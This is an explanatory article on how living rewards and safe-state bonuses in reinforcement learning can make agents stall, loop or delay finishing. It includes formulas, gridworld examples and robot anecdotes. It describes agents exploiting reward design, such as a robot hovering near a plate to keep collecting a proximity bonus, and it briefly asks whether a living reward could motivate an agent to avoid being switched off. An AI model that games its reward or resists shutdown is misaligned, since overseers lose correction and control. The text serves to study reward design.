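# Living rewards and bonuses for staying in a safe state: do they make agents stall?

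## What a living reward is and how an agent adds it up

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical scores called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. A living reward is a fixed amount that the agent collects at every step until its run ends. Designers use living rewards mostly to help an agent keep its run going early in training. For example, a small reward for each moment on its feet encourages a simulated robot to stay upright, which it must do before it can learn to walk. But finishing a task often ends the run, and the living reward stops with it. An agent may then collect more by standing still, going in circles or putting off the last step than by finishing the task.

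The term "living reward" is familiar from teaching software such as DeNero and Klein's *gridworld.py*, part of UC Berkeley's course projects on artificial intelligence. Students use it to set the reward for each step that an agent spends on an ordinary square of a grid. The default is zero, but DeNero and Klein assume in a code comment that students will make it negative, which penalizes every step. Robotics researchers usually call a positive living reward a "survival bonus" or "alive bonus".

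### A robot with a choice

Suppose a robot starts each run at a charging dock, where it can rest in complete safety. A box across the room belongs on a shelf. The robot needs fifteen moves to reach the box, and on the way it passes a step in the floor where it sometimes falls over. Shelving the box takes one more move, earns a reward of 1 and ends the run.

The agent is the part of the robot that decides what to do. At each step it observes the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next (such as where the robot and the box are), and picks an action, such as resting or moving forward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. "Always rest" and "cross at once" are both policies, though a learned policy usually assigns a probability to each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number determined by a rule the designer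 wrote beforehand. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over many runs, since the robot sometimes topples.

The sum itself is the return. Written out, it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Murphy gives γ two roles. It keeps the return finite when a run could go on forever, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also puts more weight on early rewards, so that an agent gains by reaching its goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it, and about 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. Two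 steps of dawdling at the dock therefore cost the robot about 0.02, which is not much of a deterrent.

We can also read γ as setting the chance that the run suddenly stops at each step. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping at each step, and so to a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. The horizon can be very short in real time. For an agent that acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

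If the agent collects a constant payment c at each step, n steps add up to c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and an endless stream adds up to c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the robot collects about 1.4 over the fifteen moves of the crossing, but 10 if it rests at the dock forever. Most of the argument about living rewards concerns this gap and how large the reward for the job must be to close it.

### Offset, living reward and region bonus

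"A constant reward for staying safe" can mean any of three payments, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- A **constant offset** is the same amount on top of the reward of every step, whatever the agent does.
- A **living reward** is a constant that the agent collects at each step until the episode ends, an episode being one run from start to finish.
- A **region bonus** is a constant that the agent collects only at steps when it is inside a chosen set of states. For the robot this might be the dock; for the controller of a chemical plant, a safe range of temperatures.

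The table below compares the living reward and the bonus over 100 steps, with each worth 1 per step and no discounting. The agent gets the living reward for every step before the one in which it shelves the box. The bonus region is the dock, and the agent gets the bonus for every step it begins there.

| What the robot does | Constant offset | Living reward | Region bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses at once and shelves the box | 100 | 15 | 1 |
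| Rests for 40 steps, then crosses and shelves the box | 100 | 55 | 41 |
| Topples on its fifth move, which ends the episode | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Roams the room throughout and never shelves the box | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Rests at the dock throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The robot can't change the total it gets from the offset. It can change its total from the living reward only by making the episode longer or shorter, because it gets the same living reward per step whether it roams or rests. The region bonus depends on where the robot spends its time, so a robot that roams and one that rests get different totals, even if the episode can never end.

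The offset column holds only because the count continues to 100 after the box is on the shelf, and programmers can make mistakes here. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, explain that theory usually represents the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which yields a reward of 0 from then on. A programmer who adds 1 to every reward the environment returns will normally not add 1 to those later zeros, because the program has already stopped, so the intended offset becomes a living reward. The terminal state in the Berkeley program likewise returns 0, whatever value the student has chosen for the living reward.

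### How an episode ends

Whether the distinction matters depends on the kind of task. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which there is no more reward, and how long this takes may depend on the agent. Murphy gives the example of a chatbot, where the length of a conversation depends partly on what the chatbot does and partly on how the user responds. A continuing task never ends; keeping a building at a steady temperature is close to one. Because there is no ending to postpone, a living reward is the same as a constant offset and doesn't change which policy is best. If a task's length is fixed and known in advance, the agent can't collect a constant reward for longer either.

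In practice, researchers almost always set a time limit on training episodes, even when the task has none, because their own time is finite and frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices in simulated walking, gives a default limit of 1,000 steps for the standard test environments. HalfCheetah episodes end only at the time limit, but Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid also have terminal conditions that the agent's behaviour can trigger.

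Towers and colleagues use two words to distinguish these cases. *Termination* means the episode ended because of the state the agent reached, typically success or failure at the task. *Truncation* means a time limit ended an episode that could have continued. Many learning algorithms work by estimating the value of a state, which is the return an agent can expect from there onward. After termination the agent can collect no more reward, so the value is 0. After truncation the algorithm should use its estimate of the final state's value, because the agent would have gone on collecting reward.

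Their example is a race with a fixed number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, a car may cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the last lap truncates the episode instead, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

The difference is large for the resting robot. With a living reward of 1, a γ of 0.99 and a cut-off after 100 steps, a full run at the dock is worth about 63 if the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, and 100 if it treats it as an interruption. The robot's incentive to rest can therefore be stronger or weaker depending on how the algorithm treats the cut-off, even when the reward is the same. OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending.

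*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right way to handle a time limit depends on its purpose. If the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has exactly 100 steps before the building closes, the agent should have the remaining time among its inputs, since two otherwise identical situations differ if one has 90 steps left and the other has 2. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should still count the rewards it expects the agent would earn after the limit.

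### Stalling and its opposite

Stalling means staying put, looping or delaying because this collects more reward, or is easier to learn, than doing the task. The robot stays put when it never leaves the dock. It loops when it drives in circles around the room without getting closer to shelving the box. It delays when it rests for most of the available time and crosses the room only at the end. Delay is the hardest to spot from a success rate, because the box still reaches the shelf.

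This behaviour doesn't prove that a living reward is bad, because an agent can have good reason to wait even without a constant reward. Pardo and colleagues give a small example called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a state where staying earns 0 and jumping earns 1. Jumping leads to a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step, and the episode ends after a fixed number of steps. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump. In another of their examples, each move gives a reward of −1, resting gives 0, and the episode lasts three steps, so an agent too far from any goal to reach it in time does best by not moving. Waiting maximizes total reward in both cases, and it counts as stalling only if the designer wanted the task done sooner, or done at all.

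The opposite failure is ending the episode early. Suppose that each of the robot's moves gives a reward of −0.2, that toppling carries no penalty, and that there is no discounting. A clean crossing loses 3 on moves and earns 1, for a return of −2. Toppling on the fifth move gives −1, so the robot does better by falling over. Negative rewards can push an agent toward short episodes, which researchers call termination bias, and positive rewards can push it toward long ones, which they call survival bias. A living reward is one source of survival bias, and a designer may add one to cancel a termination bias created by the other rewards.

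### The best policy and the place where learning stops

An agent that stands still may have found the best policy under its reward, or its learning may have got stuck before reaching that policy, and its behavior looks the same either way. If the robot gets a living reward of 0.001 per step and γ is 0.99, resting forever returns 0.1 and a clean crossing returns about 0.87, so crossing is the better policy for a robot that can do it. Early in training, though, nearly every attempt ends in a fall at the step in the floor, and a fall on the fifth move returns about 0.005, far less than resting. A learning algorithm gradually shifts the policy toward whatever has scored better so far, so the robot leaves the dock less often and gets less practice at crossing. Learning may then settle on staying at the dock for good.

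According to *Learning to Locomote*, a simulated walker falls forward if the survival bonus is too small and stands still if it is too large. The paper calls both outcomes local minima, meaning points from which no small change to the policy brings an improvement. Learning can stop at such a point whether or not it is the best policy, and the remedy for standing still depends on which is true. If standing still is the best policy, the designer has to change the reward, because better training will only produce the same behavior more reliably. If it isn't, a better start, more exploration or easier early practice may be enough.

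### Four views of the same payment

One view is that a constant living reward is harmless, because adding the same amount at every step raises every policy's return equally and so doesn't change which policy is best. Another is that it encourages delay, because an agent that can end the episode gives up all later living rewards by finishing the job. A third, common among people who train robots, is that agents need the living reward, because without it a beginner may learn to end the episode before it learns anything else. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) train walking controllers for humanoid robots from Boston Dynamics and Unitree, and they include a constant survival term at each step to discourage early termination. A fourth view is that designers should express safety in another way, such as through a limit that the agent may not cross or through potential-based shaping.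 Potential-based shaping adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to states, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

These views may both be right, because the first is about rewards whose total the agent cannot influence and the second is about rewards whose total it can. They differ on which case a given system falls into, and on several questions that definitions can't settle. When agents stand still, is that the best policy, or did learning stop before they found a better one? Does the sign of the reward alone decide how long an agent stays, or do the rewards at the end of the episode matter as much? Does a language model add unnecessary steps when it earns a process reward, a score for each intermediate step? Does a bonus for safe states improve safety but make the agent too cautious to be useful? And if a living reward stops when an operator switches the agent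 off, does it give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off?

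## The view that a constant reward changes nothing

In a task that never ends, such as keeping a building at a steady temperature, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every policy's return by the same amount. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that amount is 100, so policies that returned 40 and 38 now return 140 and 138, and the first is still better by 2. People who call a living reward harmless have this kind of task in mind, and they can prove their claim for such tasks.

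Write c for the constant. The new return is

G′ = (r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

The policy affects G but not c/(1 − γ), so every policy gains the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. This holds for any c, positive or negative, and however random the task is.

The result also holds without discounting. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that an agent in an endless task should maximize its average reward per step. Adding c to every reward raises that average by c for every policy. If a task lasts exactly H steps and there is no discounting, the constant adds cH to every policy's total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the general condition that a constant leaves the best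 policies unchanged if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Endless tasks and tasks of fixed length both meet this condition.

The same proof is a reason not to use a living reward for safety in such a task. If the building's controller gets 1 per step whatever the temperature, that gives it no added incentive to stay in the safe range. To create that incentive, the designer would need a region bonus, which the proof doesn't cover.

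### Where the proof stops

Now suppose the episode ends after T steps and the agent gets nothing afterwards. The constant adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which depends on T, and T may depend on the agent. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an endless run gains 100 and a ten-step episode gains about 9.6. A policy that finishes in ten steps therefore falls about 90 behind one that never finishes, and their order can flip.

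Knox and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, making it +1, every best policy avoids the goal.

The missing 90 is the value of the rewards the agent would have received after the tenth step. A designer could make the constant harmless again by adding the value of those lost rewards when the episode ends. In the example, the agent would get 100 on its last step instead of 1, whether it had succeeded or failed, and every run would then gain exactly 100. This is potential-based shaping with the same score for every state except the terminal ones, which score zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a zero score at terminal states as a standard way to keep shaping neutral in tasks that end.

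Removing the ending also makes the proof apply again. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible in two versions of the same task. Both versions deducted 10 points for a fall. In the episodic version, no rewards counted after the fall. In the continuing version, the simulator returned the robot to its starting position and later rewards still counted.

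They then ran the trained policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. With the SAC algorithm, the humanoid trained on the episodic version needed a reset only once or twice and averaged 6.2 points per step. The humanoid trained on the continuing version needed about 164 resets but averaged 8.0. Most other pairings of robot and algorithm showed the same pattern, though some differences were small. The first humanoid had learned to put avoiding falls ahead of almost everything else, because a fall lost it all the reward it might have earned later. Adding a constant to the reward would strengthen that incentive in the episodic version but leave the best policy unchanged in the continuing one.

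Sometimes nobody chooses the constant. Researchers often learn a reward function from human judgments by showing people two short clips of behavior and asking which they prefer. The usual model predicts the answer from the difference between the clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount, so the judgments contain no information about c. But in a task that can end, c may determine whether the agent finishes or stays. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often force every task to a fixed length.

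*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to continue each episode past its end with steps that have a reward of 0. Zero is then the reward the agent gets per step after it has finished, and the learned reward for an ordinary step can be compared with it.

### The same best policy, but harder to find

The proof concerns which policy is best, but it doesn't address how easily an algorithm finds that policy. Even in a task that never ends, a large constant can ruin learning. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 such tasks with simulated robots and trained four widely used algorithms on each. They subtracted the 100 from each reward before comparing scores. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, and on one humanoid walking task three of the four algorithms did worse than a policy that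 acts at random.

This happens because most such algorithms choose actions using estimated values. With γ at 0.99, an extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state. A neural network has to learn this 10,000 along with the much smaller differences between good and bad actions, and an error of 0.1% is 10 points. The offset in this experiment was extreme, since the better policies in the walking tasks normally earned roughly 4 to 13 points per step. We therefore can't infer from it how much harm a small survival bonus would do. Separately, a constant can also change how an agent explores.

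### Reward centering

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the average reward in endless tasks and subtracting it from every reward. The method is based on splitting a state's discounted value into two parts. One is the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the same for every state. The other measures how much better or worse than average the agent's prospects are from that state, and only this part helps the agent choose an action.

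One small example is a loop of three states, A, B and C. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other two moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per move.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

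Raising γ makes the ordinary values about ten times larger, but the differences between states hardly change. Centering removes the part of the value that all states share and keeps the differences. It also cancels any living reward, because adding a constant c to every reward raises the average reward by c, and the algorithm subtracts that average.

The simplest way to estimate the average is to keep a running mean of the rewards so far. This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following. Many algorithms instead learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, and the running mean then converges to the wrong average. For these cases Naik and colleagues use the algorithm's own prediction error. After moving from state S to state S′ with reward R, the algorithm computes

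δ = R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S)

where R̄ is the current estimate of the average reward and V the current estimate of a state's value. It then adds αδ to V(S) and ηαδ to R̄, where α and η are small numbers that set the speed of learning. If rewards keep turning out higher than predicted, both estimates rise.

They first compared the two methods on a row of seven states, where the policy they were evaluating moves left or right with equal probability and earns 0.25 per step on average. When the data came from that policy, both methods reduced the error in the estimated values much faster than learning without centering. When the data came from a policy that went right 70% of the time, the running mean settled near 0.5, while the estimate based on prediction errors stayed much closer to the evaluated policy's average of 0.25.

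In a harder test, the agent accepts or rejects a job from a queue at each step, and accepting one earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on its priority. Naik and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, for 80,000 steps in each of 50 runs. With γ at 0.99, the learned values were around 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At 0.999, they were around 1,434 and 0.51. Performance got worse as γ approached 1 only when centering wasn't used.

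They also made five versions of the queue by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. These versions have the same best policy, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently on them. With centering, it learned at about the same rate on all five. The pattern was similar when the agent had to move a puck, balance a pendulum or catch falling fruit.

Wan and colleagues tested centering on larger tasks and with more algorithms. In the humanoid task where an offset of 100 had been so damaging, the loss shrank to between 2% and 8%. Discount factors close to 1 still hurt performance on many tasks, though less than without centering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) adds that centering based on prediction errors can become unstable in deep reinforcement learning, depending on how the algorithm computes the error when it updates the average. Even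 so, these experiments support the view that a constant reward is harmless in endless tasks, since little of its effect on learning remains once the algorithm removes the constant.

Naik and colleagues do not extend the claim to episodic tasks, which end, and they warn that subtracting a constant from the rewards may change such a task. Their example is a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 on each step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0. This removes the agent's only incentive to reach the goal quickly and makes all policies equally good, including those that never reach it.

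### When a time limit counts as an ending

Most training runs have a time limit, which makes it less obvious whether the proof applies. If every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, the constant adds the same total to each, but an algorithm also compares individual states. If it treats the cut-off as a true ending, the constant adds c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) to the value of a state with k steps left, so the same place is worth more early in an episode than late.

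An agent that can't observe the time has to average over these cases. Suppose the robot from the earlier example usually has about 90 steps left when it is at its dock and about 10 left when it reaches the far wall. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant adds about 60 to the dock's value and about 10 to the wall's. The dock therefore looks better by about 50 points, although the robot gets the same constant in both places. Pardo and colleagues explain that this effect depends on the agent's own behavior. An agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode finds that the episode sometimes ends there, but an agent that always leaves at once never sees it end there.

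If the agent can see how much time remains, it compares states with equal time left and the constant cancels. The other remedy is to count the estimated value of the last state, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. After a cut-off at step k, the constant's total contribution is

c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ · c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

The first term is the reward the agent collected before the cut-off, and the second is the reward it would have collected afterwards. Their sum is the same wherever the cut-off falls, so the length of the training episode no longer matters.

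Bootstrapping can make a large difference in practice. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the constant reward, because bootstrapping restores all the rewards beyond the cut-off, including those for moving forward.

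Bootstrapping also depends on a reliable estimate of the last state's value. Early in training that estimate may be far too low, in which case the cut-off still acts partly as an ending. The method also applies only to cut-offs, so if Hopper falls, the total it collects from a living reward still depends on how long it stayed up.

Pardo and colleagues may have seen a result of this when they trained a Hopper agent without discounting, bootstrapping or information about the remaining time. The agent learned to hold its position and collect the bonus for staying alive. They did not repeat the run without the bonus, so we can't tell how much of the stalling came from the bonus and how much from the unstable learning they also observed in this setting.

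## The view that a living reward pays the agent to delay

If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent stops receiving living rewards when it finishes. When the living rewards it would give up are worth more than the reward for finishing, its best policy is never to finish.

### The stalling threshold

Suppose an agent is d steps away from finishing. It collects a living reward c on each of those steps and then a finishing reward G, which ends the episode. Its return is

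c(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) + γᵈG

If it stays forever instead, its return is c/(1 − γ). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

γᵈ · [G − c/(1 − γ)]

Since γᵈ is positive, only the bracket decides which option is better. Staying forever wins exactly when

c > (1 − γ)G

With γ at 0.99 and a finishing reward of 10, the threshold is 0.1. The table gives the returns for an agent that is 20 steps away.

| Living reward per step | Finish as soon as possible | Never finish |
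|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 11.8 | 20 |

The threshold doesn't depend on distance because the agent collects the same living rewards while walking to the finish as it would while standing still. Its choice comes at the end, when it can take G now, or take c now and G one step later. Waiting gains c and loses (1 − γ)G to discounting. If waiting once is worthwhile, the agent faces the same choice at the next step and waits again. So the agent should either finish as soon as it can or never finish.

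For the robot with the box, which earns 1 for shelving it, the threshold is 0.01. A living reward of 0.1 is too large, at ten times the threshold.

A positive reward per step isn't enough to make an agent stall, because finishing promptly is still the best policy when the living reward is below the threshold. But the living reward does reduce the loss from waiting. If the finishing reward is 10, an agent that could finish now loses 0.1 by waiting one step with no living reward, but only 0.01 with a living reward of 0.09. A learning algorithm then has to detect a difference of 0.01 between two values of about 10.

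The threshold also falls if finishing is risky. If the last step succeeds only half the time, and failure ends the episode with no reward, the expected finishing reward is 5 rather than 10, and the threshold drops from 0.1 to 0.05. A beginner may therefore stall at a living reward that wouldn't make a skilled agent stall.

### Patient agents stall more easily

The closer γ is to 1, the lower the threshold. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Exam Prep 4 Solutions* describes an agent that can move back and forth between two states, earning 1 per move, or leave from one of them for a reward of 100. With γ at 1/2, moving back and forth forever is worth 2, so the agent should leave. With γ at 1, it should never leave. By the formula, the best choice changes at γ = 0.99, where both options are worth 100.

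Designers often raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead, and may not notice that this also lowers the threshold. The same thing can happen when they make a robot act more often. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second with γ at 0.99, so that its horizon is about ten seconds. To keep the same horizon when the robot acts a hundred times a second, the designer has to raise γ to about 0.999. If the living reward stays at 0.05 per step, staying forever is now worth 50 instead of 5, and a finishing reward of 10 is no longer enough to make finishing the better choice.

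Lowering γ, an obvious remedy, can cause another kind of stalling. Metelli (2021), in *Exercise on Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small grid with no living reward. The agent can stay in its starting square for a reward of 0 per step or walk to a goal with a reward of 2, passing through a square with a reward of −1. The walk is worth −γ + 2γ³. When γ is below about 0.71, this value is negative and the agent stays where it is, because the penalty comes earlier than the goal reward and is discounted less.

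The designer can also raise the finishing reward, which has to be more than 100 when γ is 0.99 and the living reward is 1. In theory this works for any γ below 1, although a single reward much larger than the others can make values harder to learn.

### A grid with two exits

The best-known classroom example is a small grid from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Gao (2021) uses a version with three rows and four columns in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. The bottom right square is an exit worth +1, and the square above it is an exit worth −1. A robot starts in the top left corner. It moves in the direction it chooses 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

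The designer sets one number, the reward for entering any ordinary square. Gao gives the best policy for five cases, all without discounting.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Leave by the nearest exit from almost every square, even if it costs 1 |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept some risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a safer route to +1, with a little risk remaining |
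| Above −0.0221, up to 0 | Go to +1 but never risk −1, however long that takes |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

As the penalty per step shrinks, the robot becomes more patient and careful, but it still goes to the +1 exit from most squares. Once the reward per step is positive, it avoids that exit altogether. The change is abrupt because the threshold without discounting is 0. Even a reward of 0.0001 per step matches the +1 exit after 10,000 steps, and there is no limit on how many steps the robot can take.

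In most squares, the robot can then move in any direction. It has to be careful only in the three squares next to an exit. In the square to the left of the −1 exit, for example, it pushes left against an inner wall. It may slip up or down, but it can't slip into the exit.

Discounting makes the example less extreme. With γ at 0.9, the default in DeNero and Klein's program, the threshold on this grid is 0.1. A robot that gets 0.05 per step should still go to the +1 exit, while one that gets 0.2 should stay. In Stony Brook University's *Project 5* (2025), students have to choose settings that make an agent avoid both exits on a larger grid. The better exit there gives a reward of 10, so at the default γ of 0.9 any living reward above 1 is enough.

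A region bonus can have the same effect. An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* uses a three-by-three grid with γ at 0.99 and an exit worth 10 in one corner. Another corner gives a reward of r per step, and every other square gives −1. Students find the best policy for several values of r, including 3. When r is 3, the agent should push against the wall to stay in the bonus corner. It slips out about once in ten steps and needs a step or two to get back, so it averages roughly 2.5 per step, for a discounted total of about 250, far more than the exit is worth.

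### Loops that people reward by accident

An agent can also stall without a living reward if it can repeat a loop with a high enough average reward. That average then replaces c in the formula. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. They studied agents whose rewards come from people who watch them and press one key to reward and another to punish.

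In data from earlier experiments with Tetris and a simulated car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment. Eight of them had Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game. Knox and Stone point out that with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may be more than the trainer gives for any route to the goal.

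They first tested this on the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to reach the top of one. For each of 19 trainers, they trained new agents on the rewards that a model predicted that person would give. Training lasted 4,000 episodes, each cut off if it reached 400 steps. The agents for all 19 trainers ended with the worst possible score when γ was 1, as did the agents for 18 of the trainers when γ was 0.99.

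Knox and Stone watched five of the trainers' agents with γ set to 1, and all five were going in loops. Agents often did well at first and then got much worse. Yet for every trainer, the agent with γ at 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent with γ at 0, which considered only its immediate reward. This suggests that the looping agents had learned to maximize their reward, and that the reward itself caused the looping.

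One weakness of this test is that the trainers had originally taught agents with a discount factor of 0, and people may reward a more far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second study, in which 42 people each trained an agent live on a grid of 30 squares. Each agent had one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents learned to reach the goal reliably.

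Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Half of the people who punished more than they rewarded still created such a loop. Asking trainers to be stricter might therefore not be enough, because a single such loop can keep an agent away from the goal however negative the other rewards are.

As a remedy, Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried continuing the task after the agent reached the goal. The agent moved back to the start, and its later rewards still counted. Performance was then generally high for every γ below 1 that they tested, and the choice of γ made little difference.

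The remedy worked less well for agents that mostly updated their estimates for states near their current one, as many common learning algorithms do. Knox and Stone found that generous rewards could still cause these agents trouble when the task never ended.

### With a time limit, the agent finishes late

If the agent has only H steps and doesn't discount, refusing to finish is usually no longer its best plan. An agent that finishes on step t collects c on each of the t − 1 steps before it and then G, for a total of

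c(t − 1) + G

This grows with t, so the agent should finish on the last permitted step. Never finishing gives cH, which is less if G is larger than c.

With a limit of 100 steps, a living reward of 0.2 per step and a finishing reward of 10, an agent that walks 20 steps and finishes on the 21st gets 14. One that never finishes gets 20, and one that finishes on the 100th step gets 29.8.

With discounting, the agent should still finish at once if c is below (1 − γ)G. If c lies between (1 − γ)G and G, it should finish on the last step.

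Waiting is worse for the designer when an attempt to finish can fail. Suppose the agent in the undiscounted example is already at the shelf, each attempt to place the box succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt only uses up a step. The agent still gets its living reward for that step. Its best plan is to wait until five steps remain and try on each of them. All five attempts fail in one episode out of 32 (about 3%). An agent that started trying with 80 steps left would almost never fail to place the box.

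The agent can follow such a plan only if it knows how much time is left. Without a clock, it has to use the same rule at the shelf whether it has 80 steps left or one.

Suppose the agent succeeds whenever it tries. If it always tries to finish, it gets 10 from that point on. If it always waits, it gets 80 × 0.2 = 16. Finishing with a probability of a little under 1% per step gets slightly more, about 16.5, but leaves the box unshelved in roughly half of all episodes. So hiding the clock doesn't prevent the delay, and it may cause an agent that would have finished late not to finish at all.

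If the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption rather than the end of the task, the agent has no last step on which to plan to finish. If the living reward is above the threshold, its best policy is again never to finish.

### A living reward also makes risk expensive

A living reward can hold an agent back even when the task has no finish line. Suppose an agent can rest safely and collect c at every step, or do useful work that earns v extra per step but ends the episode with probability p at each step. If it always works, its value V satisfies

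V = c + v + γ(1 − p)V

and therefore

V = (c + v)/(1 − γ + γp)

Working is better than resting when this exceeds c/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

v > cγp/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the chance of ending the episode multiplied by the value of all later living rewards. With γ = 0.99, a 1% risk per step and a living reward of 1, it equals 0.99, so the agent should do the work only if doing so nearly doubles its reward per step.

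A γ of 0.99 already acts like a 1% chance of stopping at each step, so the work roughly doubles that chance. The run then lasts about half as long, so each step has to yield about twice as much reward. The bar is about 0.1 at a risk of 0.1% and 9.9 at a risk of 10%. Without a living reward the bar is 0, because the agent earns nothing by resting.

The designer may have wanted this caution. In its teaching slides, LRI, a French computer science laboratory, distinguishes tasks that an agent should complete as soon as possible, such as painting a car, from tasks where it should maintain a state for as long as possible, such as balancing a pole or driving. In the second kind, ending early is normally a failure, so a reward for continuing matches the aim.

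Even then, the size of the living reward matters. With c at 1 and γ at 0.99, the designer has in effect set a penalty of 99 for ending the episode. That may be reasonable if a fall destroys an expensive robot. If somebody can stand the robot up again, the same penalty will make it avoid work that the designer wants done. A simulated walker that stands still may be doing so because of this penalty, though its learning may also have stopped too early.

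In tasks of the first kind, the agent also loses future living reward when it succeeds, because the living reward stops however the episode ends. A single penalty of 99 for a fall would discourage risky work just as much without penalizing the agent for finishing. The designer would still have to choose the size of the penalty, but could base it on how bad a fall is.

### The pancake and the butter

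In a popular story about living rewards, a developer gave a simulated robot arm with a frying pan a small reward for every step of the simulation and ended the session when the pancake hit the floor. The developer expected the arm to keep the pancake in the pan, but the arm learned to fling it as far as it could, which kept the pancake in the air for a while.

According to the developer, the arm threw the pancake because it had got stuck on a worse policy than the one the developer wanted. Keeping the pancake in the pan would have earned more, because a thrown pancake soon lands. By this account, the arm wasn't exploiting its reward, though the story sounds that way, since the best policy under the reward was the one the developer wanted. The developer kept the reward for each frame and added another for how close the pancake was to the center of the pan. The arm then held the pancake there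 until the session ended.

The same developer's next robot is a much better example of stalling. It had to carry butter across a counter to a plate. It earned 2 for reaching the plate, which ended the session, and lost 0.05 every frame to encourage it to hurry. The developer also rewarded it for being near the plate, and at first set that reward too high. The robot drove as close to the plate as it could without reaching it, then stopped there and kept collecting that reward.

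The penalty per frame didn't prevent this, because the threshold applies to what the robot earns after penalties. If γ was 0.99, a finishing reward of 2 gives a threshold of 0.02 per frame. Waiting beside the plate then yields a higher return than finishing if the reward for being near the plate exceeds 0.07 per frame. After the developer rebalanced the rewards, the robot delivered the butter.

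## The view that agents need a reward for staying alive

The developer of the butter robot deducted 0.05 from its reward every frame to make it hurry. The same deduction may teach a two-legged robot to fall over, since a fall usually ends the deductions. People who train walking robots add a living reward mainly to remove this incentive.

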